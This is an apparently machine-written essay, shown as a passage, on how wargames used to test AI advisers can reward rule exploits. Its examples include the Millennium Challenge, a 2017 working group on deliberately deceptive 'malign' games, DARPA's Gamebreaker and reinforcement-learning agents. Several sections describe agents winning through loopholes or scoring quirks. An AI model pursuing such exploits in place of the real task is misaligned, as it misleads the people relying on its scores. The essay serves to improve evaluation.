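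| Missiles get through | More arrive at once than the defences can stop | Operators had switched off self-defence systems | Unknown |
| Missiles get through | As above | Blue's missiles could not hit air-launched missiles | One fewer ship lost |
| Hits disable the ships | Blast, fire and flooding | The control group set the official losses | Far heavier losses, in the naval expert's judgement |

The third row describes a real use of the method. After the attack, analysts discovered that a fault in the linked models had stopped Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The naval expert removed every hit by an air-launched missile, which was generous to Blue because real defences would miss some. Van Riper reports that this saved only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, so the fault had little effect on the result.

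The recount did not move the fleet away from the shore or restore the defences that Kernan said were off. Either change could reverse the outcome. In an invented example, if 60 missiles arrive together and the fleet can stop 40, then 20 hit. If working defences could stop 60, none would. Whether the strike would still succeed depends on how many missiles the defences could stop, which was uncertain in 2002 and can't be determined by reasoning about mechanisms.

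The fleet's position is also hard to judge because people disagreed about the game's purpose. A reporter at the briefing asked whether the exercise was meant to test fighting in crowded coastal waters, which the Navy said it wanted to do. Cash did not think it was. Placing the fleet close to shore is part of the scenario if the game is meant to test how well a fleet can fight there. But if it is meant to test how the Navy would choose to fight, the position is an artefact, and a victory that depends on it is an exploit.

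Cash said that the organisers saw the strike coming and watched Blue's staff miss it, although Blue's commander suspected something. The intelligence tool that was supposed to warn the staff had, in Cash's words, "obviously" failed. That happened before any missile was launched, so the finding still holds however the software modelled missiles. An audit that dismissed the whole attack as an exploit would have missed this finding.

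### The cost of each mistake

An auditor can patch out a real insight, or mistake an exploit for one and keep it. Either mistake can lead a tester to prefer the worse AI adviser, as the blockade game shows. One adviser recommends scattering the freighters and another recommends three escorted convoys. Under the original one-challenge rule, scattering always wins and the convoys win 41 per cent of the time.

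Suppose a real warship could stop four lone freighters in a week, but the auditor accepts scattering as a clever discovery and leaves the rule unchanged. The tester would then choose the adviser that scatters. At sea, Red would challenge every freighter, and each week only the three with escorts could get through. The island would receive at most 18 of the 40 shiploads it needs.

Now suppose that boarding a freighter really does occupy a warship for a week, but the auditor changes the rule anyway because scattering looks too easy. If the adviser that found the better plan sticks to it, it loses every game. If it switches to convoys, both advisers win 41 per cent of the time, and the tester never learns that one of them had found a plan that always supplies the island. The government then uses convoys, which fail 59 per cent of the time.

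The wrong patch can also inflate the score of an AI adviser on the other side. An AI playing Blue in the second half of Millennium Challenge would have won against an opponent ordered to switch on its radars and wait to be bombed. Its score would have been no evidence that it could cope with a surprise attack.

When the test is inconclusive, the tester can keep both versions of the rule and report both scores. Scattering then wins every game under one version and none under the other, while the convoys win 41 per cent of the time under both. The choice between the advisers then depends on how many freighters one warship can stop in a week, which a naval officer may well be able to answer.

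## The 2017 working group on wargame validity and the dispute behind it

The control group at Millennium Challenge had to decide which results counted while the exercise was running and its timetable was at risk. Most wargamers would rather establish a game's validity beforehand, but they disagree about what validity is. In October 2017 the Military Operations Research Society, a professional body for defence analysts, put the question to a working group. Stephen Downes-Martin of the Naval War College chaired the group, whose 17 members came from US military organisations, research institutes and defence contractors. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) sets out the checks that the group agreed on. It also includes papers that 13 of the members wrote after the meeting, in which they agree on much less.

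### Designing a game to deceive

The group's working definition of validity had three parts. The sponsor, who commissions the game and uses its results, must have objectives that suit a game and drive its design. The players must play the game as designed. The analysis and reporting must be honest and complete. Under the group's separate definition of utility, a game is useful if the sponsor accepts it as valid, it leads people to act on its results in a way that visibly affects national security, and it gives the participants something of value.

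A dishonest game can win the sponsor's acceptance as easily as an honest one. Downes-Martin therefore proposed that the opposite of a valid and useful game is a "malign" one, which appears valid and deceives the decision-maker into a poor decision, rather than an invalid and useless one. In his account, malign games fool intelligent and experienced leaders as well as careless ones.

The group supported this idea with research on scientific fraud. The physicist David Goodstein found three risk factors in nearly every case he studied: the culprits thought they already knew the answer, they were under career pressure, and they worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an individual experiment precisely. Downes-Martin and colleagues think all three are clearly present in wargaming, but they add that risk factors do not prove anyone has cheated.

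The group split into two teams to find out what a malign game would look like. Team A listed the features of well-intentioned games that had helped decision-makers, then the obstacles to including those features. Team B had to work out how to build an ill-intentioned game that a decision-maker would believe, then how to stop someone else from building it. Both teams collected proposals and silently sorted them into clusters before debating what each cluster meant. The group preferred this to brainstorming, which it considered discredited.

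Suppose a designer wants the blockade game to persuade a navy to buy more escort ships. Several methods on Team B's list would help. He could leave out the shipowners, who might keep their freighters in port and make the escorts useless. He could also put someone who favors escorts on the adjudication team, replace the coin with a computer program that nobody else may inspect, and omit awkward episodes from the final report. Each choice has an innocent explanation (the program saves time, for example), which makes the game hard to challenge.

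Team B then proposed 29 mitigations in seven areas:

| Area | Proposals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic linking the design to the sponsor's objectives | 5 | Vary questionable assumptions and see whether the results change |
| Independent peer review | 3 | Let an outside board approve or reject assumptions |
| Quality of the data | 5 | Keep data in an outside archive that logs every change |
| Engagement with the sponsor | 5 | Put the sponsor or a senior representative on Red's side |
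| Independent monitoring during play | 4 | Assign an honest broker to each team of players |
| Outside expertise | 2 | Recruit fraud investigators and psychologists |
| Selection of players | 5 | Move players who have a conflict of interest |

The group emphasized peer review in its final recommendations. It wanted an independent board with real authority to examine everything from the objectives and scenario to adjudication and analysis. One member, Merle Robinson, estimated that the group's checklists and reviews would add about 20 per cent to the time and cost of developing a game. This is his personal view, and he gives no breakdown. He also thinks a single acknowledged master of the craft could do the peer review more cheaply, although the result would then depend heavily on one person's blind spots.

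Downes-Martin and colleagues expected resistance to the checks, either because the checks are onerous or because people would deny that malign games are a problem. They answer the complaint about the burden by pointing to the decision's stakes for national security. They say that denying the problem ignores human nature and the history of intellectual fraud.

### What makes a game valid

Gil Cardona of US European Command considers a game valid if its design answers the question the sponsor commissioned it to answer. He gives the sponsor the "key vote" on whether it did, and would call the game valid if the sponsor goes home "feeling fed", with the objectives met. He adds that nobody should run a game to justify what they already believed.

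Jeremy Sepinsky, the lead wargame designer at the research organisation CNA, cares more about usefulness than validity but reaches a similar position. In *Is It a Wargame?* (2021), he argues that a game has value if it leaves players or sponsors better equipped for their work, and that "nothing else matters". He suggests that even Monopoly could teach people about real estate if a good facilitator led a conversation about the game's failures.

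The working group's own hypothesis is the best objection to Cardona, because a malign game leaves the sponsor satisfied. Another member, Roger Meade, was disappointed that the group cut from its briefing the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. Sepinsky's defence of bad games works for people who can discuss what went wrong. It does not carry over well to a test of AI advisers, where the sponsor may receive only a table of win rates, which the scattering exploit would make misleadingly clear.

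Peter Perla, also of CNA, distinguishes the validity of a process from the validity of its product. A mathematical theorem needs only a valid process, because it is valid if each step towards it is, but a flawless derivation in physics still fails if the event it predicts does not happen. Perla thinks that analysts who attack wargames for lack of rigour are asking for process validity, meaning a chain of logic from each cause to each outcome. He cares most about the product, meaning whether the insight that someone took from the game leads to behaviour or predictions that the real world bears out.

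By that standard even Millennium Challenge did some good. According to War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames*, Blue's commander, B. B. Bell, drew tactical lessons from his defeat and later set up more than 20 red teams in the organisations he led. John Hanley, a consultant in the working group, gives further examples of games that proved right. In one, a US Navy study group played out an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia in February 1990, about six months before Iraq invaded Kuwait. The game showed that the Navy had too few precision weapons.

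This kind of evidence comes too late for anyone choosing an adviser before a crisis. Hanley's examples are also hard to weigh because he does not count the games that were misleading. Until events show whether an insight was right, Perla can offer only a subjective standard, which a deceived sponsor would also meet: the insight is valid for someone who believes it enough to act on it.

Gary Schnurrpusch, a naval analyst, emphasises the game's inputs. In a game set in the near future, the weapons' ranges, speeds and chances of hitting should come from test data, doctrine and experience. The players decide how many missiles to fire and from where. He also expects a valid game's outcomes to reflect the players' behaviour and skill reliably, which a tester needs in order to compare AI advisers.

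The obvious way to satisfy Schnurrpusch is to add more facts, but that has a price. Sepinsky warns that a demand for accurate inputs could turn every wargame into *The Campaign for North Africa*, a board game that reportedly takes ten players nearly 1,500 hours. Hanley has a more mathematical worry. He estimates the error in a model's result as the error in a typical variable multiplied by the square root of the number of variables. For a simulation with 5,000 variables, each about 10 per cent out, that gives

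0.10 × √5,000 ≈ 7,

so the analyst can trust the answer only to within a factor of about seven. The rule treats the errors as independent. If they all leaned the same way, the result could be worse.

Factual inputs also do little to prevent exploits. Even if every quantity on the blockade card were correct, from the 12 freighters to the 40 shiploads, scattering would still win because of what the rules let a warship do in a week. Eurisko's fleets also depended on how the rules combined.

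Rubel (2006), who was not in the working group, ranks problems by how much about them is unknown, an approach borrowed from an earlier study by Hanley. A searcher may not know where a submarine is but may know the odds for each patch of sea. In a contest between two sides, the result also depends on what the opponent chooses. War is harder because people may not even know which factors matter. Most analytical methods need a well-specified problem, so Rubel argues that a game is the only suitable tool for some questions about war. The knowledge a game yields is as loosely structured as the problem, and people must use judgement in applying it.

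Rubel proposes treating the record of a game as "artificial military history". The analyst establishes what happened, traces each effect back to its causes, and evaluates the means the players used. Rubel applies this to a Naval War College game of 2000, in which networked commanders made very fast decisions and won an overwhelming victory. The official verdict strongly favored speed of command. Rubel, who watched the game, traced part of the victory to the small group playing the national leadership. The game's directors had pressed this group for quick, aggressive decisions, so the commanders could strike first. He concluded that this setting was too unrealistic to support the verdict.

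The same method would trace a scattering victory back to the one-challenge rule. However, someone has to be suspicious enough to look, and Rubel offers no independent test of the analyst's judgement. An advocate of fast decisions could have interpreted the same game differently. Rubel admits that wargamers have no accepted criteria for deciding whether a game is fatally flawed, and that organisational politics too often decides instead. He wanted a guild with common standards and a refereed journal. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office found that the Department of Defense still had no standard education and qualifications for wargamers.

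Rubel also says that the meaning of a game's result depends on how the game is adjudicated. Under rigid adjudication, an analyst can learn from who won, provided the rules represent reality well. Under free adjudication, the umpires may choose outcomes that lead to the situation the sponsor needs next. Such games can reveal defects in a plan, but Rubel says nobody can use them to see "who would win". A tester who wants a meaningful win rate therefore needs rigid rules, which a clever player can exploit.

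Some evidence from a game does not depend on the simulated outcome. Rubel points out that when players pass orders and reports to one another, they really are exercising command, so researchers can treat observations of that activity as experimental data. Similarly, an AI adviser in the blockade game really is giving advice, so a tester can observe whether it notices a missing fact or changes its plan after bad news, even if the rules for convoys are wrong.

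### Repeated plays and controlled experiments

A group of political scientists and other researchers wants to make wargames more like ordinary experiments. Reddie and colleagues (2018) argue in *Next-Generation Wargames* for online games that many people can play, which would give researchers enough data for statistical analysis. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) treat the wargame in *Wargaming for International Relations Research* as a method for building and testing theories, one that needs the same care in design and recruitment that scholars expect of other methods. In a controlled version of the blockade game, the researcher would randomly assign players to face either three or four warships, keep everything else the same, and compare their decisions.

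One play is very little evidence of skill when chance strongly affects the result. Rubel describes a classroom game in which a small Red force crippled a larger Blue fleet after five consecutive rolls of one or two on a ten-sided die, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or about three in ten thousand. A student complained, "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" Such a fluke would hardly matter over a thousand plays, but organisers run most wargames only once.

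In the blockade game, the two convoy plans win 34 and 41 per cent of the time. A tester who did not know these figures would need about 750 plays of each plan to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. No navy would assemble its officers for 1,500 games, but a computer could play them all in a moment.

Hanley replies that the demand for repeatability confuses a game with a single play of it. No two baseball games are identical, and people don't consider that a flaw in the rules. Wars don't repeat themselves either, so he sees no reason to trust a simulation more because it gives the same answer every time. Human players also learn, so a second play with the same people starts from a different position. Perla makes the same point by describing plays as "repeated, not replicated".

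This reply only partly succeeds. An experiment does not need identical plays any more than a medical trial needs identical patients. Random assignment spreads the differences between players across the groups, and statistical analysis accounts for the differences that remain. Hanley himself accepts that repeated plays can produce useful statistics if the game is simple enough. Learning between games is also less of a problem when the player is an AI, since a tester can start each game with a fresh copy that has no memory of earlier games.

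Perla's remaining objection is stronger. Even if many games about the same conflict end the same way, someone still has to show that the common cause exists in the real world and not just in the games. Scattering would win all 750 plays under the original rule, and 750 more plays would only confirm that it wins. The experimental methods can measure an adviser's performance in the blockade game very precisely without showing that the game represents a blockade.

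Repetition across different games can also mislead. Rubel describes a large military organisation that pooled findings from many wargames and gave more weight to those that recurred. Its system mostly recorded senior experts' comments. Because organisers kept inviting the same people, one person's opinion could turn up in game after game and look like a pattern.

Hanley thinks repeated play is most useful when players try something new each time. The analyst can then draw the plays as a tree, with a branch for each choice, and look for strategies that beat all the others. War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames* similarly recommends small games that organisers can reset and rerun from different starting conditions. For a design audit, varying the play is more promising than repeating the same plan, because a new branch might expose an exploit.

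### When a model can be validated at all

The Military Operations Research Society had been arguing about validation long before 2017. At one of its meetings in 1990, the military historian Trevor Dupuy strictly defined validation as confirming or proving that a model's outputs are consistent with the real activity it represents (*Military History and Validation of Combat Models*, Dupuy, 2017). *Is It You or Your Model Talking?* (Hodges and Dewar, 1992), by two analysts at RAND, a US research organisation, sets four conditions for validating a model this way. People must be able to observe and measure the situation. Its structure must stay constant over time, and also when conditions that the model leaves out vary. People must also be able to collect ample data for testing the model's predictions.

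A duel between anti-ship missiles and one ship's defences comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but a nuclear crisis does not:

| Condition | Missile duel | Nuclear crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Observable and measurable | Yes, on a test range | Partly: satellites can see forces move, but nobody can measure what leaders intend |
| Constant over time | Mostly: the physics is stable, though software and tactics change | No: leaders, alliances and weapons differ from one crisis to the next |
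| Constant when omitted conditions vary | Within limits such as weather and nearby shipping | No: a rumour or a quarrel at home might change the outcome |
| Ample data | Possible, but test firings are expensive | No: there have been few crises, and no two states have ever fought a nuclear war with each other |

The limits in the third row can matter a great deal. By Kernan's account, the ship-defence model at Millennium Challenge assumed an open sea. It might have passed every test in those conditions and still failed in the crowded Gulf. Test data may also be a poor guide to war. Hanley cites comparisons by the naval analyst Wayne Hughes in which results from structured exercises and from combat differed by factors of three, five, seven or more.

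Ground combat offers more history to test against, but the tests are less clean than they sound. Lawrence (1997), in *Validating A Combat Model (Part V)*, checked whether a model from Dupuy's school could predict the winners of past battalion-sized engagements. He ran 23 cases from the First World War. He attributed five of the problem cases to confusion over who had won, or to a difference in fighting quality that should have been predictable. Seven other runs had problems, three of which went away if he gave one side a higher rating for combat effectiveness, which he admits it may not have deserved. Adjusting a rating this way after seeing the result will make almost any model look better.

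If a nuclear crisis fails the conditions, a game about one may still have uses. Hodges had already listed some in an earlier paper. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, calls a model bad if data contradict it, if part of it is grossly implausible, or if no data clearly support or contradict it. He thinks that most of the central models of combat will never be open to adequate validation. A bad model can still:

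- organise data, or give people a reason to collect better data;
- form part of an automatic system, if someone judges the system by how well it works in practice;
- support an argument that a conclusion would hold even more strongly in reality;
- help people think of hypotheses;
- illustrate an idea that someone is trying to sell;
- train people to behave in a particular way.

None of these justifies treating a win in the game as proof of good strategy. Hodges is particularly firm that an automatic system should not be tested against the model that drives it, because that model satisfies all the system's assumptions and is therefore "the easiest possible test". An AI adviser has this advantage if it is tested in the same blockade game where it learned its strategy.

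The argument from an easier case is more useful to a tester. Hodges describes a colleague who defended a combat simulation called JANUS because it restrained the claims of people promoting exotic weapons. In JANUS such a weapon always works as advertised, so if it performs badly there, it will probably do worse in a real battle. But a good result in JANUS would not show that the weapon was worth buying.

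The same reasoning can rule out an AI adviser. In the repaired blockade game, the freighters always sail when Blue tells them to, which makes Blue's task easier than it would be with nervous shipowners. If an adviser still loses nearly every game, the tester has a reason to reject it. The argument works only if the game's other departures from reality also help Blue, or at least do not hurt it much. A plan that relied on neutral flags or on talks with Red might fail in the game, which has no rules for either, and succeed at sea. Hodges warns that such arguments get harder to check as a model becomes more complicated.

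Later writers at RAND tried to make the verdict less absolute. *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models* (Bigelow and Davis, 2003) suggests qualified judgements such as "valid for exploratory analysis" when the model or its data are very uncertain. That judgement would suit a game about a nuclear crisis, and may be the most anyone can claim while researchers still dispute what such games show about escalation by AI. For instance, an exploratory game could reveal that an adviser never considers a ceasefire, but it could not establish how often the adviser's plans would keep the peace.

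### Exploits and bias

The working group's 29 checks differ a good deal in what they can find. If an honest designer ran the original blockade game with balanced teams, written objectives and outside monitors, and reported every move accurately, the game would pass most of them. An adviser could still win every time by scattering its freighters, and the score in the report would be misleading.

Measures against interested sponsors, hand-picked players and selective reporting catch bias, here meaning pressure towards a result that somebody wants. An exploit can arise without that pressure and remain in the rules for years without anyone intending it or benefiting from it, as the crew rule apparently did in *Trillion Credit Squadron*.

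A few of the mitigations could catch such a flaw. Varying the assumptions would expose the one-challenge rule, because scattering depends on it entirely, but only if somebody had already marked the rule as questionable. A peer reviewer with experience at sea might notice the problem just by reading the card, but would be less likely to notice Eurisko's lifeboat trick, which depended on several rules at once.

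Weuve and colleagues propose dividing a game into its elements, such as participants, infrastructure and analysis, and examining each as a possible source of failure. This makes the review more complete and lets several designers share the work, but it can miss a fault that appears only when the elements interact.

Hanley suggests having separate teams model the same situation independently and compare the results. He presents this as a way to make models more objective, but it would also help testers find exploits without having to guess where the fault is. If two teams write their own blockade games, scattering will probably win in only one of them, unless both happen to limit warships in the same way. A plan that wins in both is more likely to be good strategy. However, the tester needs a second game, and the teams may share the same professional habits, as most of the *Trillion Credit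 Squadron* players seem to have done.

Team A, which was studying well-intentioned games, gave the most direct advice. It recommended trying to break a game in playtesting and then fixing the weak points. That advice is missing from the 29 mitigations, none of which involves looking for unintended ways to win. The group's final recommendations include playtesting, but the stated reason is to make sure the sponsor pays attention to the objectives and the design.

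Some precautions against bias could hinder a search for exploits. The group wanted organisers to screen players for vested interests in a particular result, and to keep play as close as possible to the sponsor's preconceptions, provided these did not drive the design. Both precautions are sensible when the aim is to get an honest hearing for uncomfortable findings. But a playtester looking for exploits needs a strong interest in winning and very little regard for how a navy normally behaves. Robinson's extra 20 per cent covers only checklists and peer review, so such a search would add to the cost.

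## DARPA's Gamebreaker and the automated search for winning strategies

In May 2020, less than three years after the working group met, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military research, began its Gamebreaker programme. DARPA paid nine teams to automate the search for winning strategies. The teams used AI to measure how balanced a game was and to find what would upset the balance.

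### The programme

DARPA's *Gamebreaker* call for proposals offered each team up to $1 million over two nine-month phases. It defined balance in the usual way, by the win/loss ratio of equally skilled players. Teams had to measure balance, identify the features that affected it most, and recommend the smallest change that would destroy it.

DARPA wanted to create imbalance as well as detect it. Commercial designers balance their games because people enjoy a fair contest, but military planners want one that favours their own side. In DARPA's *Gamebreaker AI Effort Gets Under Way* (2020), the programme manager, Dan Javorsek, hoped that methods developed on video games could later "create imbalance" in the Pentagon's own simulated wargames. If a longer-range missile tips a realistic simulation in Blue's favour, the missile may be worth buying. DARPA used video games because nobody had yet built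 the simulations it had in mind.

Each of the nine teams picked two games. Five chose StarCraft II, a science-fiction strategy game, and the other choices included a football simulator. The second game tested whether a method worked beyond the game its inventors knew best. According to Nextgov's *For the Military, Destroying the Earth in Games May Help*, the AI had to break the second game "without modifications". The call for proposals was looser and required teams to apply their methodology to the second game, which would presumably let them retrain their AI players. DARPA also planned to supply rule changes, so that teams would have to predict the effects of changes they had not chosen.

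John Breeden, who wrote the Nextgov column, doubted that any of this would work. He argued that commercial games seldom keep an exploitable flaw for long, because players find it and the developer patches it. His example was the "Zerg rush", an early flood of cheap troops that once won many games of StarCraft II but that experienced players now counter easily. The argument is reasonable for a game with a large following, but it offers little reassurance about professional wargames, which organisers usually run only once.

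Northrop Grumman's team worked with a game much closer to military use, *Command: Modern Operations*, a newer version of the commercial wargame *Command: Modern Air and Naval Operations*. Joshua Bernstein, who directed the company's work on intelligent systems, told Breaking Defense that the team aimed to find "broken states", in which one player gains an unexpected advantage. The team could replace the game's public data on missiles and sensors with more accurate figures. At first its AI would play only against other AI players.

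ASDNews' *NOC Awarded DARPA Gamebreaker Contract* (2020) reports that Iain McNeil, the head of the game's publisher, wanted to know whether the AI would find "loopholes that need assessment" or strategies that would work in the real world. The organisers of Millennium Challenge had faced the same question about Red's attack.

### What the teams published

Defense Daily reported that the final demonstrations would take place in August and September 2021. DARPA's programme page now marks Gamebreaker complete but lists no results. The findings of Northrop Grumman's AI in *Command* do not seem to be public. A separate Air Force competition used the same game, but NSIN (2021), the defence innovation office that ran it, says only that the winner's agents completed several scenarios with "competent results".

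The few published papers deal with much smaller games. In *Toward Automated Game Balance* (2021), DeLaurentis, Panchal and colleagues at Purdue University had programs play microRTS, a simple strategy game for AI research. They trained a neural network to predict each player's chance of winning, estimated how much each feature of the game contributed to the prediction, and adjusted the important ones until the game was fairer. In a Purdue thesis, *Feasibility of Game Theory and Mechanism Design Techniques to Understand Game Balance*, Balasubramani points out that such methods can also create an imbalance if the designer or a player wants one.

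The most detailed result comes from the team led by the defence company BAE Systems. In *Game Balancing using Koopman-based Learning*, Avila, Fonoberova and colleagues (2021) studied a small StarCraft II battle between Marines (human soldiers) and Roaches (alien creatures). They varied each side's health and attack strength by up to 50 per cent and played each of 601 combinations ten times. They used the 6,010 recorded games to build a mathematical model that predicts how a battle will develop under any given settings.

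To balance the game, they looked for settings that made the quantity

J = (m₁₅ − r₁₅)² + (m₁₆ − r₁₆)² + … + (m₂₀ − r₂₀)²

as small as possible. Here m₁₅ is the fraction of the Marines' original health that remains at step 15 of the battle, r₁₅ is the same fraction for the Roaches, and so on up to step 20. J is zero if the two sides weaken at exactly the same rate over those steps. One solution cut the Marines' attack from 7 to 4.39 and the Roaches' attack from 21 to 17.23. Ten games under each version gave these averages:

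| | Original | "Balanced" |
|---|---|---|
| Games won by the Marines | 100% | 20% |
| Length in steps | 14.5 | 65 |
| Marines' health at the end | 55% | 2% |
| Roaches' health at the end | 3% | 16% |

The fights became much closer, but the Marines went from always winning to usually losing. Avila and colleagues explain that StarCraft II is deterministic, so the same starting position always produces the same winner, however narrow the margin. Two of their ten starting positions slightly favoured the Marines and eight slightly favoured the Roaches. They conclude that the probability of winning is a problematic measure of balance in such a game. This is a problem for the programme, which defined balance by wins and losses.

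They also used the same ready-made AI players for every combination and assumed that the two sides stayed about equally skilled. That assumption is doubtful, because a good commander whose soldiers had lost a third of their firepower would probably fight differently, and these players could not learn to. The figures show how one pair of fixed players performs under different rules, and two players who adapted might find the "balanced" version very one-sided.

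### How automated playtesting works

Game companies were using simulated players before Gamebreaker. The method usually goes like this:

1. Write a fast copy of the rules, without graphics or anything else that does not affect the result.
2. Supply players. A programmer can give them rules of thumb, or they can learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays repeatedly and becomes more likely to repeat choices that earned a reward.
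3. Play thousands of games and record every choice and result.
4. Look for plans that win against everything, and for options that no successful player ever uses.
5. Try any suspicious plan in the original game.

In *Exploring Gameplay With AI Agents*, De Mesentier Silva, Borovikov and colleagues (2018) did this for *The Sims Mobile*, a life-simulation game for phones. They rebuilt its basic mechanics as a separate program, in which an agent could play in minutes what took human testers days. Thousands of simulated games exposed actions that were too strong or too weak, and rewards that made no difference to players. The company changed the design as a result.

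The fast copy can introduce errors. Suppose a copy of the blockade game mistakenly lets each warship challenge four convoys a week, when the original card allows one. Scattering the freighters fails in the copy, so the auditors never learn that it wins every time in the original. Step 5 catches exploits that exist only in the copy, but not those the copy has accidentally removed. To find those, someone has to compare the two sets of rules, which is ordinary verification.

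A program can search the rules as well as the plans. *Where Does Balance Break?* (2026) presents a method for finding the settings at which a game stops being balanced when the tester can run only a limited number of simulations. In the blockade game, the setting to vary is how many lone freighters one warship can challenge in a week. If it can challenge only one, scattering always wins. If it can challenge two, Red can turn back six unescorted freighters a week, so only 36 shiploads arrive by the end of week six and scattering always loses. The auditor can therefore ask a naval officer whether a warship could stop two lone freighters in a week.

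This improves on the working group's advice to vary questionable assumptions, because nobody has to guess which numbers are questionable. But a program can vary only what the designer wrote down as a number. The blockade game leaves out shipowners, so no search of its settings will reveal that they matter.

### Red Force Response

A British project shows how much reinforcement learning can find in a military simulation. *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, a NATO-published paper by Chance, Pender and colleagues, describes an agent called Red Force Response. They built it for the UK's defence laboratory to warn Blue's planners what an enemy might do. An auditor could use the same kind of agent, though this project was not an audit.

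In the main scenario, Red's aircraft must destroy Blue's armoured vehicles before the vehicles capture two bridges. After training on 17,587 complete plays of the scenario, the agent won 91 per cent of its games, compared with 27 per cent for a plan written by a human user. Training and evaluation together took about 16 hours on a rented computer.

Chance and colleagues replayed the games to see how the agent won. Its aircraft waited at the edge of Blue's air defences until all the planes that attack radars and missile launchers could strike together. Its fighters also protected a satellite ground station, because Red did better when it kept receiving the satellite's reports. Both tactics work for reasons that clearly apply in real combat. However, the simulator leaves out fatigue, morale and fuel, so the aircraft could wait without running low on fuel. To apply the test for exploits, an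 auditor should add fuel limits and play the scenario again. Waiting might well still work, because the whole battle lasts only an hour.

The risks the agent took are harder to defend, and Chance and colleagues concede that a real Red commander might find them unacceptable. The scoring may partly explain them. A unit earned a point for each enemy it destroyed, and each surviving unit earned one more if Red destroyed all the armour, so an aircraft that was destroyed after hitting its target gave up very little.

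The team also trained agents in *Command: Modern Operations*, where Red had to defend a stretch of coast against tanks and a frigate. Red won 85 per cent of those games, but Blue followed the same plan every time. A real opponent would have changed the plan after a few losses, and nobody knows how Red's agent would have performed against that.

### Why balance is a weak check

Balance is worth checking, but it doesn't show that a game is well designed. If equally skilled players each win half the time, neither side has an unbeatable plan. The game could still have almost any other fault. For example, a game decided by one coin toss is perfectly balanced, even though the players' choices don't affect who wins.

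Automated balancing makes this worse, because the program keeps any change that evens out the wins. Rupp, Eberhardinger and Eckert (2025), in *Simulation-Driven Balancing of Competitive Game Levels with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to swap pieces of a game's map until two simulated players did equally well. *Level the Level* (2025) extends the method to players with different abilities and notes that a level can be technically balanced in a way that is "not the intended outcome".

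Something similar could happen to the blockade game. Suppose the designer notices that Blue wins every game under the original one-challenge rule, and adds a hard winter. The players toss a coin before the first turn, and on tails the island needs 60 shiploads instead of 40. Scattering delivers 54 against a competent Red, so Blue now wins exactly half the time. Sending three escorted convoys wins only about 21 per cent of games. The game is now balanced, but scattering is still far better than convoys, and escorts are still irrelevant.

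An average can also look balanced when the results behind it are not. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *WGSR-Bench*, tested a language model in 16 scenarios on MiaoSuan, a Chinese wargaming platform. The model set objectives and ordinary code turned them into moves. It played against a standard computer opponent for each side, which the results call the "red demo" and the "blue demo". These are three of the scenarios:

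| Scenario | Win rate against red demo | Win rate against blue demo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030111194 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2120131194 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2010131194 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the top row, the agent lost every game against one opponent and won every game against the other, although its average of 0.50 might suggest a fair contest between equal players. The other two scenarios have the same average, even though the agent's results depended entirely on the opponent in one and not at all in the other.

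Yin and colleagues do not explain the split, which has at least four possible causes. The scenario may favour Red so heavily that Red wins whoever is playing. The red demo may be a better program than the blue demo. The agent may play Red better than Blue, perhaps because of the code that turns its objectives into moves. Or the games may be nearly identical, as in the StarCraft II battle, so that a small advantage decides all of them.

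Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The paper does not give the number of games, but every win rate is a multiple of 0.10, which suggests ten. An agent with a true win rate above 26 per cent would lose ten games in a row less than 5 per cent of the time. The agent also did better against the blue demo than against the red demo in 14 of the 16 scenarios, with average win rates of 63 and 19 per cent. A difference across so many scenarios suggests that the cause lies with the opponents or the agent at least as much as with any one scenario.

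A tester could narrow down why Red won by having the agent play both sides against a copy of itself. If the two sides win about equally often, Red probably won the demo just because the agent playing it was stronger than its opponent. If Red still wins nearly every game, the tester should repeat the test with several quite different agents. If Red keeps its advantage with all of them, the advantage probably comes from the scenario.

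Even a scenario that passes this check may misrepresent war. Real conflicts are rarely fair, so an accurate game about a small island and a powerful neighbour might be very unbalanced, and balancing it would make it less accurate. A designer can also balance a game whose facts are wrong, and the equal win rates can then encourage too much confidence in it. War on the Rocks warns of similar overconfidence in large simulations of future wars, which produce precise-looking output from guesses about enemies and untested weapons, often hidden in the code.

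### What a search proves

If u(s) is the win rate of plan s against a given opponent, the best response is the plan that makes u(s) as large as possible, out of all the plans the rules allow. A search tries only some of them, say s₁ to sₙ. The best plan it finds cannot beat the best plan there is, so

largest of u(s₁), …, u(sₙ) ≤ u(best response).

The result of a search is therefore a lower bound on how well a player can do. Establishing an upper bound requires a search that covers every plan, or a mathematical proof.

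Chance and colleagues' coastal scenario shows how loose the bound can be. They trained three agents with the same algorithm but different rewards. One earned rewards for military success, and another for reaching situations it had failed to predict, which encouraged it to explore. The third earned both, and it outperformed the other two by 18 and 14 per cent. A team that had tried only the ordinary military rewards would have thought Blue's fixed plan much safer than it was.

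Luck can make even the lower bound too high. Suppose an auditor tries 100 plans that each truly win half the time, and plays each one 20 times. There is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will win 15 or more games and look like an exploit. The auditor should therefore replay the best plan in fresh games before believing its score. Chance and colleagues did something like this by evaluating the trained agent in 200 new games, which makes their 91 per cent figure accurate to within about four points.

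For a test of AI advisers, the worst plan is one that does very well in the game and very badly in reality. Imagine a larger computer version of the blockade game, with these invented figures:

| Plan | Wins in the game | Assumed success at sea | Overstatement (points) | Auditor tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three escorted convoys | 41% | 35% | 6 | Yes |
| Sail only at night | 55% | 45% | 10 | Yes |
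| Scatter the freighters | 80% | 15% | 65 | Yes |
| Send ships out again after Red turns them back | 98% | 5% | 93 | No |
| Charter neutral ships | 20% | 60% | −40 | Yes |

The fourth plan works because the software puts a freighter back in port as soon as Red turns it away, so Blue can keep sending it out that same week until it gets through. The auditor never thinks of this. He reports scattering as the worst exploit, with an overstatement of 65 points, and the designer fixes it. The game then looks sound, because the highest known score is 55 per cent, for sailing at night.

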